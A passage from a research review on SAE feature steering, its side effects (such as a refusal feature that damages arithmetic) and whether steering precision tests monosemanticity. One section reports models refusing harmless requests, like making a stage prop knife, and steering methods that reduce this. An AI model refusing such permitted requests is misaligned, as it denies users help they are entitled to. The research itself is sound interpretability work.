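Grant and colleagues instead changed how DAS learns its directions. They added a penalty for the distance between each altered activation and the average of natural activations with the same intended values. On synthetic data, training with this penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The directions also transferred better to classes not used in training. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. They warn that smaller divergence makes dormant pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

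These studies make it credible that unnatural activations cause some side effects. But they steer along fitted curves, average differences or DAS directions, so it is unclear how much the same corrections would help with dictionary features. A single decoder direction is a straight line, and following a curve would usually mean changing several features together.

### How much unnatural strength can explain

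Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether the size of a change to the model's activations determines the damage. When they suppressed three Qwen3 features together, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, some recipes and repair instructions turned into templates filled with meaningless codes. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random changes altered the length and angle of the activations by nearly the same amount. Suppressing only the philosophy of mind feature, at similar distortion, produced the codes in 1 of 90 answers, too few to distinguish its effect clearly from that of suppressing all three.

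Vocabulary variety fell to 65% of its normal level with random directions and with the single feature, and to 56% with the three features. So distance from normal activations seems to explain much of the general loss of quality, while the direction of the push affects the kind of damage.

Mild steering shifted Claude 3 Sonnet's answers on topics close to a feature's concept, at strengths that left general knowledge almost intact. Accuracy on the social-bias questions also held up for most features, according to the appendix by Durmus and colleagues. Excessive strength is therefore unlikely to explain these shifts. Steering may still have activated the anti-abortion feature in an unnatural context, because the feature did not appear to fire on texts about immigration.

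Duan used much smaller pushes, steering at a strength of 1 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Lee and Heimersheim found that two real activations in layer 6 are about 82 units apart on average, so if the decoder directions have length one, his push covers about 1% of a typical distance. In his tests on new texts, output probabilities changed little, with an average KL divergence of at most 0.007 in GPT-2, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Even so, steering a GPT-2 feature typically moved 12 to 15 later features by more than 0.05. Average stability, ignoring sign, was 0.54 to 0.61 for groups of GPT-2 features but only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B.

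Effects that vary this much at such low strength are unlikely to come from leaving a plateau. Duan measured side effects partly on texts where the feature was inactive, so unnatural context could still contribute to the variation. But effects also varied when Hoang and colleagues removed features only where they naturally fire. Their method compares two SAE reconstructions, and Grant and colleagues found that such reconstructions differ measurably from natural activations. However, the variation is too widespread for that difference to be a likely explanation.

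Unnaturally strong steering can therefore explain most of the general collapse, which largely disappeared at low clamp values in Phi-3 Mini. It explains little of the variation between contexts, which persists under very weak steering and under ablation. It also does not explain why the anti-abortion feature shifted answers on immigration in a politically predictable direction.

A feature's effects can vary between contexts without being off-target, though, and neither Duan nor Hoang and colleagues judged whether the changed outputs belonged to one concept. The fourth premise of the argument against monosemanticity is that changing some features with a single apparent concept changes unrelated outputs. This premise is therefore well supported for features that experimenters add or clamp, but much less so for features that they rescale or remove where the model itself has activated them.

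## Which explanation predicts the side effects

The four views differ on when side effects should appear and what they should look like. The table has a separate row for a new SAE trained on the same model because retraining an SAE doesn't change the model's weights.

| Question | Impure feature | Superposition | Many readers | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do side effects grow with decoder overlap? | Not necessarily | Yes | Only where the overlap is learned | No |
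| Are they related in meaning? | No | Mostly not | Usually | Yes, under the right label |
| Do they recur with a new SAE for the same model? | Often not | Yes, if it finds the same direction | Yes, if it finds the same direction | Yes, if it finds the same direction |
| Do they recur in a retrained model? | Unclear | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Do they survive at natural strength? | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | No prediction |
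| Does a better label remove the surprise? | No | No | Only if it gives a rule for each context | Yes |

An impure feature, whose direction mixes two concepts, can still be far from every other feature in its dictionary. The mixture may come from how one SAE happened to divide the activations, and another SAE could divide them differently. Retraining the model should replace accidental connections with different ones, because in the toy model of Olah and colleagues only the useful weights agreed between two copies.

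### Forecasting side effects before steering

In June 2026, Duan tried to predict side effects from statistics that require no steering. In each of four models, he steered with 300 features, one at a time, at $\alpha = 1$ on 48-token Wikipedia passages. The passages for each feature included some where it fired strongly, some chosen at random, and some where it fired weakly or not at all.

Duan scores each feature on stability $S$, ignoring sign, and on collateral spread $C$. With $\Delta_i$ for the change in logits in passage $i$, $\bar\Delta$ for its average over the $n$ passages, and $N_i$ for the number of later features that move by more than 0.05, the two scores are

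$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\big|, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_i N_i}{\sum_i \lVert\Delta_i\rVert}$$

A feature that moves 12 later features on average, with logit changes of average length 4, has a collateral spread of 3.

The two predictors most relevant to the four views are decoder crowding and the direct effect on logits. Decoder crowding is the average absolute cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. The direct effect on logits is the length of the logit change that the feature's decoder direction would cause if it went straight to the output. The table gives the strongest predictor of side effects in each model. Pythia has two rows because its two outcomes had different best predictors. "Later features moved" is the raw count, before division by the size of the effect.

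| Model | Predictor | Outcome | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Decoder crowding | Later features moved | 0.466 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on logits | Later features moved | 0.391 |
| Pythia-70M | Decoder crowding | Stability | −0.360 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Length of the encoder vector | Stability (signed) | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct effect on logits | Later features moved | 0.464 |

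Even the best of these, with a correlation of 0.466, explains only about 22% of the variance in rank. Duan searched 224 pairings of a predictor with a main outcome in each of the three smaller models, which would inflate the strongest correlations somewhat, but they are far too strong to be chance.

The Llama figure of 0.464 needs more caution. Decoder directions have equal lengths in the other three dictionaries but vary in Llama's, so $\alpha = 1$ pushes harder with some features than with others. The direct effect on logits correlated at 0.672 with the overall size of the effect, so part of the 0.464 probably reflects harder pushes. But the strength of the push does not explain everything. When Duan combined all the predictors except activation strength, they still correlated at 0.474 with the count divided by effect size.

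He then tested whether the forecasts could pick out good features. For each model, he fitted a formula on some of the features, ranked the ones he had held back, and steered with the best-ranked ("clean") and worst-ranked ("messy") features on new passages. Each group had 25 to 32 features.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral spread, clean | Collateral spread, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
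| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The clean group did significantly better on both measures only in GPT-2, though the difference in collateral spread ($p = 0.020$) was no longer significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia, only the gain in stability was significant, and in Gemma and Llama, only the reduction in collateral spread was. Llama's reduction, about 26%, is the most convincing of these because the two groups had effects of nearly equal size. Gemma's reduction was only 4%, and its clean features had slightly larger effects, which lower the collateral spread score because it is divided by effect size.

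Duan repeated the GPT-2 test at steering strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2. The clean group's stability was about 0.603 each time, so the variation between passages does not come from steering too strongly. The clean group's advantage in collateral spread was significant at 0.5 and 1 but not at 2 ($p = 0.20$). The fixed cut-off may be responsible, since stronger steering pushes many features past it, not just the closest neighbours.

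The study has a more basic limit as a test of the four views, because it counts the later features that change but doesn't measure whether they are related to the steered one.

### Why crowding leads in only one model

As the superposition view predicts, GPT-2 features with closer neighbours moved a larger number of later features. Stronger pushes cannot explain this, because all the decoder directions have the same length. The very low strength does not count against the superposition view, since a later feature that is already active needs an overlap of only about 0.05 to move by 0.05.

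Accidental overlap can't be the general explanation for how far side effects spread, because crowding did not predict the spread in Pythia. A forecast of the number of later features moved, based on crowding alone, had a correlation with the true count of 0.43 in GPT-2, 0.17 in Gemma and −0.05 in Pythia. Pythia's dictionary is of the same type as GPT-2's and almost as crowded, with an average of 0.369 against 0.390. Crowding did go with lower stability in Pythia, so it has some relevance there.

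Crowding may simply be a poor measure of interference. How strongly feature $i$ responds to another feature's direction $d_j$ depends on its encoder vector $w_i$, as in

$$w_i \cdot d_j = \lVert w_i\rVert \cos(w_i, d_j)$$

Two features can have encoders with the same cosine of 0.1 with the steered direction but different lengths, say 1 and 3. Steering at strength 5 raises their inputs by 0.5 and 1.5, and whether each feature fires then depends on its bias. Costa and Tolooshams show that an SAE can limit interference by adjusting its encoder lengths and biases without changing its decoder directions. Duan's measure of crowding compares only decoder directions, so these adjustments don't change it.

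This doesn't support the view in Gemma, where the best predictor was the length of the steered feature's encoder vector. Steering adds the decoder direction and doesn't use the encoder, so the encoder vector's length can't cause the instability, though it presumably correlates with something that does.

Differences between dictionaries could also explain why the best predictor changes. The four models came with three types of SAE, so Duan cannot say whether the model or the SAE is responsible. When he replaced Llama's dictionary of about 32,000 features with one of about 128,000 for the same layers, the forecasts remained accurate but the reduction in collateral spread was no longer significant. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied six models, deleting features that fire on only one token in the vocabulary. The results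 differed more between families of SAE than with scale within a family. In one family, the token's rank stayed within a factor of two of its original value 96–98% of the time.

Crowding also helps steering produce its intended effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the smallest steering strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. More crowded features tended to need less strength, with a correlation of −0.546 across 73 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and between −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was about zero among the Qwen3 8B features that responded at all.

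In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features pointed about 3.4 times as far towards refusal as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. Some of this difference may come from the method, because the researchers defined the refusal direction as the average of the features they had selected. Even so, turning up a crowded feature seems to activate others with a related meaning. The later features that changed in GPT-2 might also be related to the steered feature, in which case the 0.466 would be as consistent with learned overlap as with accidental interference. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so they cannot settle this either.

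### Effects that carry over to a second dictionary

If a side effect comes from how one SAE divided up the activations, it should often disappear when someone trains another SAE on the same model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, has the closest evidence, though from vision models. For each of three combinations of model layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs from different random starting points and paired their features by decoder direction. Li then removed a feature and, separately, its partner, and compared the resulting output changes $e$ and $e'$ over a set of images:

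$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert e' - e\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert e\rVert^2}$$

The effect carries over if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. It did for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the combination, and for none when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the pairs.

Two features can point the same way and still have different effects, because they may fire in different places. Li calculates the same error for what the two features contribute at the layer where they act:

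$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $r$ is the ratio of the features' overall activation, and $\rho$ is the cosine between their patterns of activation. With identical directions and equal activation, the error is $2 - 2\rho$, so a pair passes only if $\rho$ is at least 0.875. A rule based on this error misclassified at most 1.3% of pairs in any combination on the first set of test images.

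So much of what a feature does can depend on the SAE's random starting point, which favours the impurity view. But Li compares whole effects, without separating side effects from intended ones. Applying the same comparison to the refusal features of Phi-3 Mini would show whether a second SAE also has a refusal feature that damages arithmetic.

### A vector built from measured effects

Attempts to make steering more precise also provide evidence about what causes the side effects, since a fix should work only if it changes their cause. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) introduce SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), which replaces a feature's decoder direction with a vector chosen for its effects. To measure those effects, they steer Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, feed the text it writes back through the model, and record how much more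 or less active each SAE feature is than in unsteered text.

After measuring 50,000 steering vectors in this way, they fit a linear formula that predicts the feature changes $\hat y$ from any steering vector $x$:

$$\hat y = xM + b$$

The column $M_j$ is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature $j$, and $b$ holds the changes that steering tends to cause whatever the vector. To target feature $j$, they use

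$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

The subtraction moves the vector away from those common changes. A judge model scored short texts for nine topics on whether they contained the topic and were coherent, and the researchers multiplied the two scores. At the best strength for each topic, the average was 0.360 for SAE-TS, 0.217 for vectors made from the difference between activations on contrasting prompts, and 0.129 for ordinary decoder directions. For London, SAE-TS scored 0.538 and the decoder direction scored 0.006.

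This success counts against the idea that later layers force the poor result, because another vector worked much better with the same layers. It fits the impurity view, on which the decoder direction represents the concept poorly. It fits the label view less well, at least for London. The target feature fires on text about London, and the new vector produced such text, so the label described the firing correctly and the problem was the decoder direction. Another feature in the same dictionary, which fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", fits the label view better. Turning it up makes the model write the digits of years, and a label such as "a year comes next" would cover both the firing and the effect.

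The superposition view gets no support from the test of the standard least-squares solution (the pseudoinverse). On that view, a vector chosen for its effects could cancel unwanted overlaps, but the pseudoinverse, which aims to raise one feature while holding the rest still, averaged only 0.120. This failure doesn't refute the view, because a vector with 2,304 coordinates cannot set 16,384 effects independently. The scores cover only the topic and coherence of very short texts, and nobody checked whether the targeted vectors affect the model's arithmetic.

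### Features trained for their effects

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, changed the SAE instead of the steering vector. Instead of the $k$ most active features on each token, as in a TopK SAE, their gradient SAE keeps the $k$ features with the highest value of

$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,\lvert d_i \cdot \nabla L\rvert\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activation, $L$ is the language model's prediction loss, and $\beta$ sets how much the estimated effect on that loss counts. With $\beta = 100{,}000$, features that barely affect the model's predictions seldom win a place, so training shapes the dictionary around those that do.

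In GPT-2 small, steering with gradient SAE features added, on average, more than five times as much probability to the tokens their directions point towards as steering with TopK features did, and less to other tokens. The second result partly follows from the first, because probabilities sum to one. In one example, the gradient SAE's direction for AI still put 0.73 of the probability on tokens outside the ten it pointed towards most, compared with 0.90 for the TopK version. Human raters who saw only activating texts found the two kinds of feature about equally easy to interpret.

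On average, decoder directions were closer to their nearest neighbours in the gradient SAE than in the TopK SAE. If crowding were the main cause of scattered effects, steering with the gradient SAE should have been less precise, but it was more precise. The superposition view is consistent with this result only if the extra overlap is between related features, in which case the overlap would be learned.

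The result gives the impurity view some support, because changing how the SAE selects features improved their effects while the language model stayed the same. But the improvement came largely from having fewer features that did almost nothing, and the strongest features in both dictionaries had similar effects. Having fewer ineffective features makes a dictionary easier to steer with, but it doesn't explain why a strong feature has two unrelated effects. The result is little evidence for or against the many-readers view, because the test covers only a few tokens and doesn't trace what happens between the feature and the output.

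### Steering with neighbouring features

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026), Liu, Wang and Zou try to make use of the overlap between features. They build on methods that steer with many features at once, chosen by how differently each fires on good and bad examples. SAEs often split one concept among several similar features, some of which score badly on this measure, so the new method gives some places in the selection to neighbours of the best features and weights each neighbour by its cosine similarity to them.

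Including neighbours raised success rates in all 24 comparisons on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, with gains ranging from almost zero to 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain was in making Llama's text less toxic, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. Fluency hardly changed. Random features did not give the same improvement. In one comparison on Gemma, the original method succeeded 68.6% of the time, the version with neighbours 70.2%, and a version with random features in their place 67.0%.

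The gains from adding neighbouring features are consistent with many close neighbours sharing a meaning and later parts of the model using them together. If the overlap were mostly accidental, adding neighbours should have diluted the effect. The gains also suggest that one feature often represents a fragment of a concept, which is a different problem from mixing several concepts. A label for a fragment could name the right subject but be too broad.

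Liu and colleagues' individual examples are less clear than their averages. A feature for anger had neighbours for profanity and strong negative emotions, with cosines of about 0.2. A feature for medical test results had a much closer neighbour, with a cosine of 0.44, but that neighbour was labelled as a punctuation feature. Either the overlap is accidental or one of the labels is wrong.

Neighbours that point in similar directions also add up to a longer vector than perpendicular ones would, so some of the gain may come from stronger steering. Three perpendicular directions of length one have a sum of length 1.73, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that three overlapping ones in a Qwen3 model had a sum of length 1.91. As with SAE-TS, the tests measured success and fluency, but not damage to unrelated abilities.

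### An experiment that would separate the views

This evidence is indirect because each study changes one thing and measures a different outcome. A better experiment would apply four interventions to the same features and measure the same side effects each time. Phi-3 Mini's refusal features would be a good place to start because changing one of them made the model worse at school mathematics. The sample should also include features that Duan's method ranks as clean, features it ranks as messy, and random features changed by the same amount.

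To test features at their natural strength, an experimenter would remove each one only where the model has activated it and compare SAE reconstructions with and without it, as Hoang and colleagues do. The refusal feature is probably inactive on ordinary arithmetic, so the test needs prompts that activate it and also involve arithmetic, such as a borderline request that includes a sum. If the feature interferes with arithmetic in normal use, removing it should make the sums more accurate. If accuracy did not improve, that would mean the damage depends on unnatural strength or context, which favours superposition over the impurity and many-readers views.

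**Overlaps removed.** For a neighbour with direction $n$ of length one, the experimenter would steer with

$$d' = d - (d \cdot n)\,n$$

rescaled to the length of $d$. With several neighbours, one subtracts the projection onto all of them together. It would be best to do this separately for neighbours that often fire alongside the feature and for those that never do. If removing overlap with features that never fire alongside it restored the arithmetic and left refusals intact, that would be strong evidence for accidental interference. If both effects shrank only when the experimenter removed overlap with frequent companions, the overlap was probably learned. The neighbours should include later features whose encoders respond to $d$, since decoder angles alone can miss them.

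Holding one later component at a time at its unsteered value during steering would test the many-readers view. If holding a single attention head this way raised accuracy on school mathematics from 35.6% to 70%, compared with 82.5% without steering, that head would account for about 73% of the lost accuracy.

Blocking can miss a side effect that two components both carry, so it is also useful to run the reverse test, where only one component receives the push. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used both kinds of test on steering vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added near the end of the model acted mainly through an MLP layer and directly on the output, and attention contributed little. The procedure would be the same for a dictionary feature.

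**Labels rewritten from effects.** The test would give one model the changes that steering causes on half the prompts and have it write a label that names a single concept. A second model would use that label to predict the changes on the other half. The test would compare these predictions with those made from a label based on activating texts and from a random feature's label. An output score cannot replace this test because it ignores side effects. If the new label predicted both the refusals and the wrong answers, that would mean the old label was wrong.

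Even if the other explanations fail, defenders of the impurity view would still need to find another direction in the same layer, from a second SAE or a method like SAE-TS, that raises refusals just as much without affecting arithmetic.

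## Whether steering precision should count as a test of monosemanticity

If amplifying a feature changes only outputs related to its concept, that is some evidence that the feature is monosemantic. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable steering precision is as a test. A reliable test would agree with other measures of purity, and pure features would pass it while mixed features failed. Most of the evidence on its reliability is indirect, because researchers usually measure whether steering has the intended effect and seldom check whether it also changes unrelated outputs.

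### Agreement with other measures of purity

In the largest comparison, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a judge model could use the features' labels to predict which texts activate them, and its steering by the AxBench ratings for concept, relevance and fluency. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

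The agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active features per token. It fell to 0.18 at about 160 active features, and at about 520 it was −0.22, which is not significantly different from zero.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the sharpness of the model's next-token predictions, which raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328. Each SAE's percentage improvement had almost no correlation with its interpretability (−0.07), and they conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the most effective features. I think that conclusion is premature, because they correlated interpretability with percentage improvement rather than with the steering score after selection. An SAE whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.20 improves by 100%, but it still steers worse than one whose score rises by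 75%, from 0.20 to 0.35.

These results provide little evidence about precision in any case, because they compare averages for whole SAEs and the steering score does not measure damage to unrelated abilities. In their work on Gemma 2, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that few features within a single SAE had both a high input score and a high output score.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, come closer to measuring side effects. Their purity measure asks how differently a unit activates on different classes of text, such as positive and negative film reviews. If $p_i$ is the distribution of its activations on class $i$, $m$ is the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy in bits, the score is

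$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(m) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if a unit activates identically on every class and 1 if its activation distributions for the different classes never overlap. On a set of news articles, the average was 0.339 for the final-layer neurons of Gemma 2 2B and 0.692 for an SAE with about 65,000 features. The score covers only the classes in the dataset, so a feature that fired on both sports news and Arabic script could still get a 1.

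They then tried to remove one class from the model's representation, and measured how much more accuracy fell on that class than on the others. One method sets the relevant units to zero. Another, called APP, multiplies each activation by one minus the probability that it came from the target class, so an activation that is 90% likely to come from that class keeps a tenth of its size. On film reviews, APP produced a gap of 59.6 percentage points with the SAE and 37.7 with neurons, while zeroing produced gaps of 0.2 and 2.3 points, respectively. Over all datasets, SAEs and measures, APP worked better on SAE features than on neurons in 36 of 40 comparisons, but zeroing did so in only 11. If they had tested only zeroing, the purer units would have seemed to give no better control.

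The paper gives both scores for two SAEs. The one with the higher purity score also allowed more precise removal with APP, judged by accuracy, on four of the five datasets. This modestly supports agreement between purity and removal precision, but the case was an easy one because the researchers intervened just before the model's output, where no later layers could spread the effect. A later version by Fereidouni and colleagues adds a second model, DeepSeek-R1, and reaches the same overall conclusion.

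Agreement looks much stronger in image models. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, count a feature as monosemantic if the images that activate it also activate many of the same other features. The similarity of two images with active feature sets $A$ and $B$ is $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. If one image activates features for wings, beaks and feathers and another activates wings, beaks and sky, they share two of the four features, so their similarity is 0.5. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it.

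To test whether coherence scores predict control, researchers trained a classifier on the SAE's activations, deleted the features that mattered most for a class, and measured the drop in accuracy on that class. Across 18 SAEs for each of three image models, the average coherence score correlated with the drop from deleting one feature at 0.72 to 0.84. But they did not report the effect on other classes, and because the classifier takes the SAE's activations as input, deleting a feature does not change the image model's own computation. Sparsity could also explain the correlation, even if purity had no effect. Many of the SAEs with only ten active features per image had high coherence scores, and deleting one of ten active features removes more information than deleting one of 64.

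A proof in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* shows why we shouldn't assume that a feature that fires on only one concept also affects only that concept. Suppose natural activations have two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, but $y$ is always zero. Two networks with outputs $x$ and $x + 5y$ then behave identically on all natural text. Steering along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ raises the first output by 0.8 and the second by $0.8 + 5 \times 0.6 = 3.8$. No amount of data on when the feature fires can determine which effect steering will have.

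The proof requires a direction in which natural activations never vary, and a large enough sample of text may have no such direction. The experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. When the researchers ablated single features in four models, predictions from gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases, while predictions from how activations vary with the output were right in 17–35%. The second method scored below half partly because many features were inactive at the one position it used, and the researchers counted a prediction of no effect as wrong.

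### Nearly random directions that pass

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs could pass standard tests without learning their directions freely. In one comparison, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point throughout training. On RAVEL, which tests changing one attribute of a city without changing the others, these SAEs scored 0.728 and fully trained ones scored 0.720. A judge model predicted when their features would fire with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs.

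The restriction is fairly loose. A direction of length one with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this layer of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of only about ±0.02, so training can still aim each direction quite well. The scores fall as the restriction tightens.

| Decoder directions | Longest learned component | Causal editing score |
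|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1.00 | 0.720 |
| Cosine of at least 0.80 with random start | 0.60 | 0.728 |
| Cosine of at least 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.712 |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.681 |
| Fixed at random | 0.00 | 0.562 |

An intervention that changes nothing scores 0.5, and directions fixed at random score barely above that. The steering test therefore separates trained directions from purely random ones, and does so more clearly than a test of how well single features identify a concept, where trained directions scored 0.721 and random ones 0.669. But it doesn't separate well-aimed directions from mostly random ones. In a later layer it separates hardly anything, because even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.512.

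RAVEL also swaps sets of features together. Many directions that each isolate a concept poorly can add up to one that isolates it well, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that any single feature is monosemantic.

Steering vectors made without an SAE are a simpler counterexample. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five ways of stopping models from refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The simplest subtracts the average activation on one set of examples from the average on another. The resulting vector includes everything that differs between the two sets, so we have no reason to expect it to represent a single concept. Yet all five methods reduced unnecessary refusals while largely preserving the models' general abilities and their refusal of harmful requests.

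Precision alone is not sufficient for monosemanticity. One of the methods makes its vector more precise by subtracting the part that points towards justified refusal. This protects justified refusals by construction, but it does not make the remaining vector represent a single concept. The DAS subspace for a city's country was also precise, even though it spanned most of the activation's dimensions.

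### Pure features that fail

Researchers can only check whether pure features pass the steering test in a model whose true features they already know. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a small self-published study, uses a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The study trains SAEs on the compressed activations, matches each true feature to the closest decoder direction, and measures how specific that direction's effects are. Specificity is the change in the matching output divided by the average change in the other outputs.

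Better matches had more specific effects. The correlation between the cosine of the match and the logarithm of its specificity under ablation was 0.657 across a good SAE and a deliberately poor one. In a repeat of the experiment that left out features that never fired, the correlation was 0.859 for the good SAE and 0.471 for the poor one. So steering and ablation track purity when the SAE is good, but are harder to interpret when it is poor.

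The good SAE's median specificity, the change in the target output divided by the average change in the others, was 133.8 under ablation and 37.7 under steering. With 31 other outputs, a steering specificity of 37.7 means that the others together moved $31/37.7 \approx 82\%$ as much as the target. Under ablation, they moved 23% as much. Each true feature is a single thing by construction, and the toy network has no later layers to respond to it, so the effects on other outputs must come from overlapping directions or imperfect matches. This is the best evidence here that a test of precision can penalise pure features.

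Two true features in the toy network can also point in opposite directions along the same line. For one such pair, an SAE feature fired on every sample of the first true feature and on none of the second. Its firing looks pure, and turning it up raises the right output, but pushing it below zero raises the second feature's output instead. Across five such pairs, steering towards the true feature on which the SAE feature was silent had specificities of 143 to 310, although ablation had no effect. Whether an SAE feature like this passes a test of steering precision therefore depends on which way it is steered.

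Larger studies with known variables give mixed results. Makelov and colleagues built reference features by hand that gave good control over names in GPT-2, so clean directions can pass a steering test in a real model. In the formal-language models of Menon and colleagues, clamping features that closely tracked a known variable often had no effect.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found an intermediate result on the same task of completing a sentence about two people with the right name. Features that fired when a particular name was the answer had a specific but partial effect. Removing one lowered the model's preference for that name by about 0.7 logits, from a baseline of 3.8, and had little effect on other prompts. The features were mostly weak on those other prompts, so the small effect there is only limited evidence of specificity. Removing 15 of the features at once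 left the model correct 98% of the time, probably because it stores the answer in several places.

Among ten of these features, those that fired most selectively tended to have the smallest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With so few features, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that more selective features are weaker. It is still a reason not to rank features by selectivity. A weak effect can be confined to one concept, so a test that required strong steering would wrongly fail these features.

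### What a pass and a failure are worth

One argument for counting steering precision is that people use labels to predict what steering a feature will do. Someone who labels a feature "refusal" and then turns it up expects more refusals and no change in arithmetic. If arithmetic gets much worse, the label has failed to predict the effect. Another argument is that evidence from firing is easy to get. Korznikov and colleagues fixed every encoder vector at random, so that training could change a feature's firing only by adjusting its threshold. A judge model could still predict the firing of about 30% of the features in one SAE with over 70% accuracy. Steering provides an additional check on such features because their labels were chosen without testing their effects.

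However, a steering experiment tests the feature's direction, the network that responds to it, the label that defines the expected effects, and the steering strength all at once. A poor result means that at least one of these is at fault, but doesn't identify which. The removal experiments of Fereidouni and colleagues illustrate this because they changed only the method of suppression and kept the SAE and the labels the same.

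Passing a strict steering test can be stronger evidence that a feature is pure than failing is that it is mixed. Suppose that half of all features are pure, and that 30% of pure features and 5% of mixed ones pass. A feature that passes is then pure with probability $0.30/0.35 \approx 86\%$. One that fails is still pure with probability $0.70/1.65 \approx 42\%$, only slightly below the original 50%. If mixed features often pass too, as the results with restricted decoders suggest they might, a pass is weaker evidence of purity. Nobody has measured these pass rates for a real dictionary, and they would change with the steering strength.

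Precision can therefore reasonably count as evidence of effect purity for a stated intervention, but it does not settle whether a feature is monosemantic in every sense. Precision also has to mean that the changed outputs belong together, which the stability and collateral scores Duan uses do not measure.

### Matching each result to a claim

"Monosemantic" tends to cover three separate claims: that a feature fires on one concept, that it does one thing, and that it is safe to steer with. The studies above differ in which of these they test.

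| Result | Claim it can test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy (Wang and colleagues) | Fires on one concept | Ignores effects |
| Separation of text classes (Fereidouni and colleagues) | Fires on one concept | Covers only the chosen classes |
| Removal of a class (Fereidouni and colleagues) | Does one thing, for a set of features | Acts only at the last layer |
| Deletion in image SAEs (Filus and Pokuciński) | None directly | Never changes the image model |
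| Causal editing (Korznikov and colleagues) | Does one thing, for a set of features | Covers a few attributes |
| Toy-model interventions (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*) | Does one thing | No later layers |
| Removal of name features (Munigety) | Does one thing, where the feature is active | One task in one small model |
| Tests under attack (Goyal and Daumé) | Safe to steer with | No SAE features |

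A feature can still detect a concept reliably when its effect on the model's output weakens. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the name features' activations fell by only 10–20%, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42. The features still perfectly separated prompts where their name was the answer from prompts without that name. After the rewording, a company could therefore still rely on them to monitor the model, but they would be only about half as effective for controlling it.

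The claim that a feature is safe to steer with is the most demanding of the three because it depends on everything the model might be asked to do. It also requires monosemanticity the least, since a thoroughly tested mixed vector may be safer than an untested pure feature.

### What to report

Munigety proposes five stages for studying a feature. Researchers first write down what would count as success, and then extract candidate features. They test the candidates by intervening, repeat the tests on reworded or unfamiliar text, and finally measure error rates in the intended use. The most useful rule is to treat a feature that merely fires on a concept as a candidate, not a finding. The fourth stage should also test firing and effects separately, because they responded so differently to rewording. Munigety's example of the last stage uses assumed error costs, so its estimated savings illustrate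 the method but are not evidence that it works.

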